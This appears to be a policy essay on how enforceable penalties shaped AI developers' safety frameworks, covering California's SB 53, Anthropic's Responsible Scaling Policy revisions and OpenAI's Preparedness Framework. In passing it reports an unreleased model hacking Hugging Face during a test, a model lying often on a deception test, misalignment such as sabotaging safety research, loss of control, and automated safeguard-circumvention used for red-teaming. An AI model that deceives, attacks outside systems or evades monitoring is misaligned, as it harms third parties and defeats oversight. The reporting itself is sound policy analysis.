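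On average, groups pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged. Grading raised targets and pledges but had a weaker effect on contributions. The biggest difference came when students knew the grades would arrive at the end. These groups contributed 19% more than ungraded groups, which cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%, but a difference of that size could be chance.

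When students graded each other at the end, those who had pledged more got worse marks for the same contribution. A high pledge therefore risked a worse mark, yet students in these groups still pledged more than ungraded students did. However, a bad mark from strangers is a very small penalty, and the experiment included no fines.

Pledges also partly predicted what students gave. Almost every student who pledged little gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot.

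Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, found a more encouraging pattern among real countries, where experts rated the most ambitious pledges as also the most credible. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that they surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists from the UN climate conferences. These experts rated how ambitious each country's pledge was, given its economic strength, and how likely the country was to keep it. Europe led on both measures. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the difference in credibility than any other factor, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained very little.

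The United States did badly on both measures, partly because, as Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* notes, the survey ended in 2020, when the US pledge was four years old and the Trump administration was in office. The ratings are also opinions, so an expert who admires a government may give it high marks for everything.

Even if the ratings are accurate, they compare different countries. Governments with good institutions may both promise more and deliver more, even if any single government would become less reliable by promising more. Victor and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the boldest Paris pledges are mostly empty, but they don't show that a country could raise its pledge without losing credibility.

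In *The Ambition Trap* (2025), Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues found the opposite, that countries were less likely to carry out more ambitious Paris pledges. The two studies may disagree because they measured ambition differently. Tørstad and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in five large democracies and found that people cared far more about whether a target would be met than about how strict it was. If voters think this way, politicians have a reason to promise less even when no law penalises failure.

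### From governments to companies

The students' groups are closer in size to the handful of leading AI developers than to the 195 or so countries in climate talks. A group usually failed if one or two people gave almost nothing in the first round, because the others then cut their own contributions. Only one of the 11 most successful groups contained such a person, whereas the six least successful averaged 1.7 such people each. An AI developer that sees a rival ignore its safety promises might react the same way.

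But governments have ways of dealing with such a company that they lack with each other. A government can refuse to buy from a company that won't make a promise or breaks one, whereas nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a stable climate. A company can decline to join a voluntary scheme, as Meta did with the EU's code of practice, but it can't withdraw from a law the way Canada withdrew from Kyoto, unless it stops doing business where the law applies.

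The largest difference between states and companies is that a legislature can fine companies without their consent. States mostly have to consent to their own penalties, and a state that punishes another, for example with tariffs, often hurts itself too. Victor's explanation for soft enforcement is that those who fear a penalty will refuse it. This applies less to companies, although they can lobby against the law.

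Governments used this power with oil tankers, another case that Downs and colleagues discuss. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships would no longer pump it out mixed with oil. Ports could refuse or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and one day of detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fines. Nearly all owners complied, although the equipment was expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

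The penalty doesn't fully explain the result, because an inspector can check a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. The owners also had no say in what the certificate required of their ships, whereas AI developers write much of the standard that California's law enforces.

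## How did AI developers respond when their own safety frameworks became enforceable?

On January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 made large AI developers liable to fines for breaking their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a second document to satisfy the law and kept the original framework. OpenAI's second document repeats most of the original's danger thresholds but omits the specific safeguards attached to them and the promise to halt development. Goetz and Scott's theory predicts something like this, but the penalty is at most part of the explanation, because the fine is tiny and there are ordinary legal reasons for writing a second document.

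### What the law punishes

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy, lists ten matters that each company's framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crime by a model acting without human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

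The company must then comply with what it has written. If it doesn't, it owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or if it makes a false or misleading statement about its risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, though the act protects employees who report violations. The act doesn't define how to count violations, so the maximum penalty for a release that skipped three promised safeguards might be $1 million or $3 million.

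The act also has a good-faith exemption, which covers statements that were honest and "reasonable under the circumstances" but not breaches of the framework. A developer that honestly misreads its own promise therefore still breaks the law, although a court might reduce the penalty. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep optional promises out of the framework.

Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and added the good-faith exemption. An earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had much higher penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts them at up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or up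 to $10 million and then $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing.

$1 million is very little compared with these companies' revenue. Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

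Readers of a forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, disagreed about whether the law would lead companies to say less. One argued that its penalty for misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Others replied that the law requires companies to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The first reader answered that the incentive still applies to interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. Research on company forecasts suggests that both sides are probably right.

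### Anthropic's second document

Anthropic endorsed the bill, writing that the requirements would formalize practices that it and other developers already followed. It gave as an example its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it first published in 2023. Rather than use that policy to comply with the law, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

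The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic announced that it would use this framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

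In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments when competition intensifies. Because Anthropic's voluntary policy is separate from its compliance framework, this protection covers mainly what the company put in the framework. Two months later, version 3 of the voluntary policy dropped the promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic announced this change publicly, so it wasn't made quietly. SB 53 probably wouldn't have prevented it even if the voluntary policy had been binding, because a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

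Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and writes that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to safeguards. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can explain a general approach without tying specific safeguards to each level of risk. The act requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each matter, and the Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what the developer discloses.

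### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the law involved OpenAI, which released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI said in its safety report for the release, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. It had no definite proof that the model was so capable, but the model had passed all three sets of tests that OpenAI used as warning signs, and the company could not rule it out.

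OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to protect any model rated High in cybersecurity against theft, guard against misuse by customers, and, before using the model on a large scale internally, guard against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a High-rated model without the misalignment safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

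OpenAI replied that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that the company was confident it had complied, that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that OpenAI's own experts agreed.

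The framework's text gives some support to both sides. In its table of requirements, the safeguards column for a High cybersecurity rating lists the misalignment safeguards with no condition about autonomy. The neighboring column, on risks, describes the danger from models that can get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI applies that condition to the safeguards too. This is possible, but the plainer reading is that the listed safeguards are required. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

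OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills because it could not rule them out, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though OpenAI had no robust test for this. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use checked activity only after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's own system card would be strong evidence of a breach.

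The act's good-faith exemption would help OpenAI defend its statement that it had complied, but as worded it would not excuse the breach itself. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI wrote the disputed passage in April 2025, five months before the governor signed SB 53, so the fine can't explain why it was unclear. The dispute does show that a specific promise can expose a developer to allegations of breach. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had listed the safeguards that a High rating required.

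### OpenAI's second document

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates in the text as the framework that California requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

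Much of the old text survives. Here is how the two documents treat the same subjects:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Second-highest cyber threshold | Model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Nearly the same words, adding "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
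| Safeguards at that threshold | Protection against theft, misuse and, for large-scale internal use, misalignment | "Appropriate" measures that suit the model and its release |
| Release | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless further measures sufficiently minimize it |
| Development at the highest threshold | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty to halt |
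| AI that speeds up AI research | Separate thresholds for human-level help and for fully automated research | One part of a wider category, loss of control |

Gallagher's charge of thinness against Anthropic two months earlier also fits OpenAI's new document in some respects. The safeguards lost the most detail. A watchdog repeating the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation under the new text would have to show that OpenAI's measures were not "appropriate", or that the remaining risk was too high. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which an outsider would find much harder to challenge than a missing item on a list.

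Dropping the promise to halt was a limited loss, because in the Preparedness Framework OpenAI had promised to stop developing a model at the highest threshold only until it had specified adequate safeguards, by standards it would write itself. The new document allows continued development "where the residual risk falls within acceptable levels", which implies that OpenAI might refuse permission when the risk is higher. But that implication is weaker than a promise to halt, and would give a prosecutor little to enforce.

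The enforceable document requires more in other respects. It counts much smaller disasters as severe, and it covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the older framework does not track. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, sets no threshold for it, and warns that most of its levels for loss of control may change substantially.

The more specific document, the Preparedness Framework, may still be partly covered by the law. SB 53 forbids developers to make false or misleading statements anywhere about their "management of catastrophic risk". If OpenAI said it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, it could owe a penalty for the statement. Here, however, it could plead good faith. A critic might also argue that the Preparedness Framework meets the act's definition of a framework, which is a set of documented protocols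 for managing catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI can't exempt it by giving the title to another document. The act does not address what happens when a company publishes two such documents.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the European code

The other large American developers had frameworks before the law took effect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists Meta's version from July 2025, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September 22, a week before the governor signed SB 53. California's legislature was already considering the bill while the companies worked on these versions, but they were published too early to show how the companies reacted to the final law.

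An incident that Gallagher describes shows why a framework's wording matters. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The law had not yet taken effect. Because the limit was a number, anyone who looked up the score could see the problem, so a company that expects fines has a reason to avoid numerical limits.

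Google's case came six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its framework requires new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had already been running on that model. SB 53 leaves developers to describe, in their own frameworks, how they decide when a modified model needs a new report, so they benefit from setting a high threshold.

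The European Union leaves developers less room. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, explains that the EU's AI Act binds any company that deploys in the EU a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless regulators grant a waiver. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta must still show that it complies in some other way, and it can expect more questions from regulators. Refusing therefore did not exempt Meta from the penalties, and the other companies' signatures are not good evidence that they welcome the penalties.

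The code sets minimum requirements that developers can't leave out of their frameworks. Signatories must consider the risks of manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. They must normally bring in independent evaluators for each new model, and the code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access. They must also secure the model against insiders and non-state outside groups.

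The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Both second documents are also used to comply with this European law, so a company that worried about penalties while writing them would have worried mostly about the European fines.

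### Did the fines cause the change?

Both second documents exist because of the new laws, but it is harder to judge whether fear of penalties made them less demanding than the originals.

Even California's $1 million fine could lead developers to promise less, because drafting a more general document takes only some lawyers' time. A court's finding of a breach would also damage the company's reputation.

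Legal definitions also explain a good deal, and OpenAI cites them as its reason for not using one document for everything. It says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. To use a single document, OpenAI would have had to lower its definition of severe harm from thousands of deaths to about 50 and add a category for manipulation. Some of the vagueness comes from the regulators. The passage of the EU code reproduced by the Future of Life Institute calls for safety mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", and OpenAI also uses the word "appropriate".

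But a company can meet these definitions and still be specific. METR (2025) published a model framework based mainly on the European code, with sections on safety measures, security measures and how well they work. OpenAI could have copied its own list of safeguards into such a document, as it copied the thresholds. OpenAI describes the new document as only a public summary of the framework it keeps for European purposes, so the full version may contain more. That explanation doesn't apply in California, where the published document is the one OpenAI designates.

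The developers may also want freedom to revise their frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, writes that the company has always been able to revise it, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. SB 53 leaves that freedom largely intact, but it does not let developers depart from the text first and correct it afterwards, as OpenAI's critics accused it of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. It is hard to tell whether developers want this kind of flexibility or want to avoid paying for a breach.

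The timing doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic published its second document two weeks before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its own almost four months after the Codex release and about two months before European enforcement began. Companies would have acted on those dates whether they feared penalties or were only meeting deadlines.

Some of the developers' other conduct counts against the idea that they want to promise as little as possible. Anthropic endorsed a law under which it could be fined, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments have the power to block dangerous releases. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) called for a national framework that builds on the state safety laws. These positions are still consistent with caution about the developers' own promises, because a law would bind their rivals too.

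The OpenAI comparison is better evidence than the vague wording of the older frameworks, because the two documents come from the same company and have almost the same thresholds. Uncertainty about where the danger lies therefore can't explain why the enforceable document has fewer specific safeguards. The most likely explanation is that the law led OpenAI to write a second document, and that legal caution, probably due in part to penalties, kept the firmest promises out of it. One pair of documents can't show how much the penalties contributed. It also doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models less, since the company says it still uses the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks.

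### The case for letting developers write the rules

Supporters of SB 53 might not regard a thin framework as a failure. The legislature's stated purpose was transparency, and the public learns more from a short framework that a company follows than from a long one that it ignores. Anthropic praised the law for leaving developers free to choose their safety measures, and argued against locking in technical methods "that may not make sense over time". Gallagher reports a similar argument from Dean Ball, who says the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. A company that faces a fine for abandoning an outdated safeguard might keep it instead of adopting something better.

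Gallagher accepts that legislators should probably not write technical standards, but objects to companies writing the standards that bind them. In accounting, an independent board of experts writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and Gallagher proposes something similar for AI. This answers Ball's worry about expertise better than his worry about speed, since a standards board can also be slow.

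The need for flexibility can justify letting a company change its safeguards, which SB 53 already allows, but it is a weaker reason for never naming them. New York's RAISE Act will help show whether companies left out detail by choice. From January 1, 2027, it requires more detailed frameworks than California does, according to Kodama and Chen, so Anthropic and OpenAI will have to decide which safeguards they are willing to put in writing.

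## Why did Anthropic replace hard commitments with public goals?

Fines cannot fully explain why AI developers promise less. Anthropic made its best-known retreat in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, after it had written a separate document to comply with California's law. On February 24, 2026, the company dropped the policy's implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It added a list of dated safety goals and promised only to report on them.

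Under the old policy, each dangerous capability called for a set of safeguards, which Anthropic named AI Safety Levels. Anthropic would have to stop if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards, and it wrote in the 2023 version that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling". The policy also had an escape clause, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes as growing over time. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it covered any competitor about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

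Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will at least maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, which the old policy treated as Anthropic's own future duty, is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely.

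The goals are in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its progress openly. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic's old policy never included a financial penalty. Breaking it would have brought embarrassment, lost trust and trouble with the company's own staff. The episode can therefore show what happens when people treat a promise as binding, but not how a company would respond to having to post a bond.

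### Karnofsky's case against hard commitments

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to develop safeguards faster and to give regulators tested practices to copy.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy partly worked. It required Anthropic to make it very hard to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to build filters into products, handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers to exempt. They cooperated because the policy had made the goal official, and Karnofsky believes the models became harder to misuse as a result. If he is right, the promise made the models safer even though breaking it carried no financial penalty.

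The next level of safeguards was much harder to build. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company's models would reach thresholds that called for protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good, because competitors would treat it as an opportunity.

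The hard commitments put pressure on the people who judged the models, because if they found that a model had crossed one of the policy's lines, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

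Anthropic rarely had clear enough evidence to resist that pressure. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after research that included a large randomized trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this situation would seem to be crying wolf.

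The distant goals also stopped motivating people. Staff could put heavy resources into projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

He had thought of the 2023 policy as a first draft, but people inside and outside the company came to see any loosening as dishonorable. He writes that if he had expected this, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy. He helped to write the promises, and his response is what Goetz and Scott's theory predicts. The penalty he had in mind was other people's disapproval.

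Karnofsky's account is limited evidence, because he is defending a change he led and guessing what he would have done in 2023. The promise had also become harder to keep. In 2023 the thresholds for a pause were far off, but by 2026 Anthropic expected to reach them soon. A company might drop a promise at that point whether or not it was easy to revise. Karnofsky wishes the change had come much sooner, which suggests that fear of looking dishonest kept the promise in place longer.

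Fear of fines cannot have started the change, because Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, about seven months before California's governor signed SB 53.

The new approach relies on goals that are ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky and his colleagues asked the people who would do the work whether they thought each goal was possible. Someone who misses a goal can expect public embarrassment, annoyed bosses and a worse performance review. Karnofsky admits that these consequences are a weaker threat than having to stop training models, but he hopes that realistic goals will make up for the difference, much as Ugandan pupils saved more in an account with looser rules.

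### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right. They object that Anthropic gained from a promise other people relied on, and think it should face the consequences of breaking it.

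There is evidence that Anthropic's staff presented the promise as firm. When a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move.

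Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argues that Anthropic used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Goetz and Scott would call the resulting losses detrimental reliance. If the promise did delay legislation, the loss fell on people who had no say in the policy.

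Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, replies that the company hoped its example would make such rules easier to pass. But Thomas concedes that many employees, and much of the 2023 text, made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be, and says this showed poor judgment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denies the company made a U-turn.

Mowshowitz also objects to what replaced the promise. The old escape clause let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold first, while under the new policy Anthropic could be the first to cross a threshold. In a later post, Mowshowitz argues that aspirational goals are fine alongside hard commitments, but that the new policy contains no hard commitments.

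The sharpest disagreement is over the angry reaction to any change in the commitments. Karnofsky sees it as a reason to avoid rigid promises. Mowshowitz replies that the anger was what enforced the promise, since a company that broke its word would face no other consequence. They may both be right, because the promise would have meant little without the anger, but the anger also made its designer wish he had asked for less.

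Chris Painter of METR likes the new risk reports but worries about losing clear thresholds. He fears that if no threshold forces a company to stop, danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm. The Midas Project's objection to companies writing their own rules also applies here.

Williams and Freund changed their minds as they studied the policy. At first they disliked it, mainly because a company that has not promised to pause is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reports. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so in their view it gave up an ambitious promise that had little credibility, and the world lost little actual safety.

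They also argue that if Anthropic had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk beyond its competitors', even if they added a lot. They therefore prefer openly dropping the promise. They suggest that Anthropic could still have made unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

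### How the public goals have fared

By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had closed seven goals with target dates. It reported the outcomes itself in *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has met or changed.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three long-shot security projects | April 1, 2026 | Began two by April 2 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
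| List the parts and costs of a highly secure research environment | May 15, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Counted as complete on July 8 |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
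| Build an internal method for getting round its own safeguards that does as well as outside testers | January 1, 2027 | Achieved October 6, 2026 |

This is a fairly good record, and the last goal was demanding. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways to trick its filters, and the goal was to build a system that did this at least as well as they did. When Anthropic set the goal, it said it had only "moderate confidence" of success. The system was tested against the best human attempts on eight questions and three generations of filters, and it won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. A company that had to pay for missing its goals might have left this one out.

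Anthropic did worse on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It also tested its arguments for the models' good behavior less thoroughly than it had intended. In July it had changed the 90-day deadline for publishing updates to the constitution, which now runs from when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, not from when it changes the text internally. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company more time.

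Anthropic gives a reason for each change on its roadmap page. For example, it moved the May deadline so that staff could work on broader security improvements. In the policy, Anthropic promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it. Outsiders checking whether it has kept that promise have to rely on Anthropic's account of its own priorities.

None of the roadmap goals would require Anthropic to hold back a model. They involve building tools, writing reports and improving security, which the company can do while it trains the next model. The good record is therefore little evidence that public goals can replace a promise to pause.

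The policy has also become easier to revise. Anthropic changed it three times in the 29 months before version 3 and four times in the four and a half months after.

### Did dropping the pause make Anthropic more candid?

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once a bad finding no longer risked triggering a pause. AI that speeds up AI research was an early test of this prediction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the threshold for such AI as met if the company sees or expects AI progress to double in speed for reasons plausibly due to automation.

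On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. The company said it relied on what it expects from future models, according to the declaration quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, in the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

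The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction, since the old policy would have attached severe consequences to it. But the declaration appeared in documents that Anthropic filed to sell shares, so the company may have made it to avoid lawsuits from investors.

Anthropic may also have been slow to reach this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier, agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, either Anthropic was still somewhat reluctant to report bad news after dropping its commitment to pause, or the threshold is hard to measure.

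Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes keeping complete records of its important AI development work and having AI systems search them for signs of sabotage or theft. In October it still listed this safeguard as a goal for January 1, 2027, so it has declared the threshold met before that target date. The old policy was supposed to prevent this, but a public goal allows it.

### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

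In explaining the new policy, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would, on its own, pause or significantly slow its work because of a policy like this. Less than six months later, OpenAI provided a partial counterexample.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework and possibly the first of its kind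 over cyber risks.

The framework was only one of the causes. Shortly before, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, cites both events. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

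OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 after putting new security requirements in place. Four days later it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The threshold therefore deserves credit mainly for the restrictions on Astra itself. A company whose model had just hacked an outsider would have tightened security anyway, and probably paused some training. But the framework gave OpenAI a reason to restrict Astra before it had harmed anyone and before the company was sure what the model could do.

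The slowdown was expensive, though outsiders can't tell how expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. Twenty-five days passed between the first warning and the announcement that Astra was safe enough to release.

OpenAI's conduct also bears on Karnofsky's claim that severe consequences push staff to judge models too leniently. Its framework told it to halt development at the Critical threshold, yet it reported a possible crossing early. The halt was mild, however, because it would last only until OpenAI had specified its safeguards. The length of the delay could explain why OpenAI kept its promise, which held it up for some weeks, while Anthropic dropped one that might have held it up for years.

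California's fine probably had little to do with OpenAI's pause, because the company acted on its voluntary document and not on its enforceable one, which has no explicit duty to halt. At the same time, OpenAI began to rewrite the voluntary document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that it did so just as models were reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI says it wants to add safeguards, and outsiders will be able to check whether it has when it publishes the new text.

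### Anthropic delays training in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a delay in release and quotes Amodei as saying that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

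Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its employees' use of one model while testing it further. It is experimenting with a two-week wait before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones.

Amodei cited no rule requiring the delay and said no incident had prompted it. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles that should become law, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

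The delay is therefore evidence that a company can slow down at its own expense without having promised in writing to pause. But a company can attribute any late project to caution, and nobody outside Anthropic knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun. Anthropic also gains politically if the delay persuades lawmakers or competitors to follow its lead.

One critic, Mowshowitz, had set a harder test in the spring, when he promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written two days after the announcement, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. Six weeks is also far less than the years Karnofsky feared the old policy might demand.

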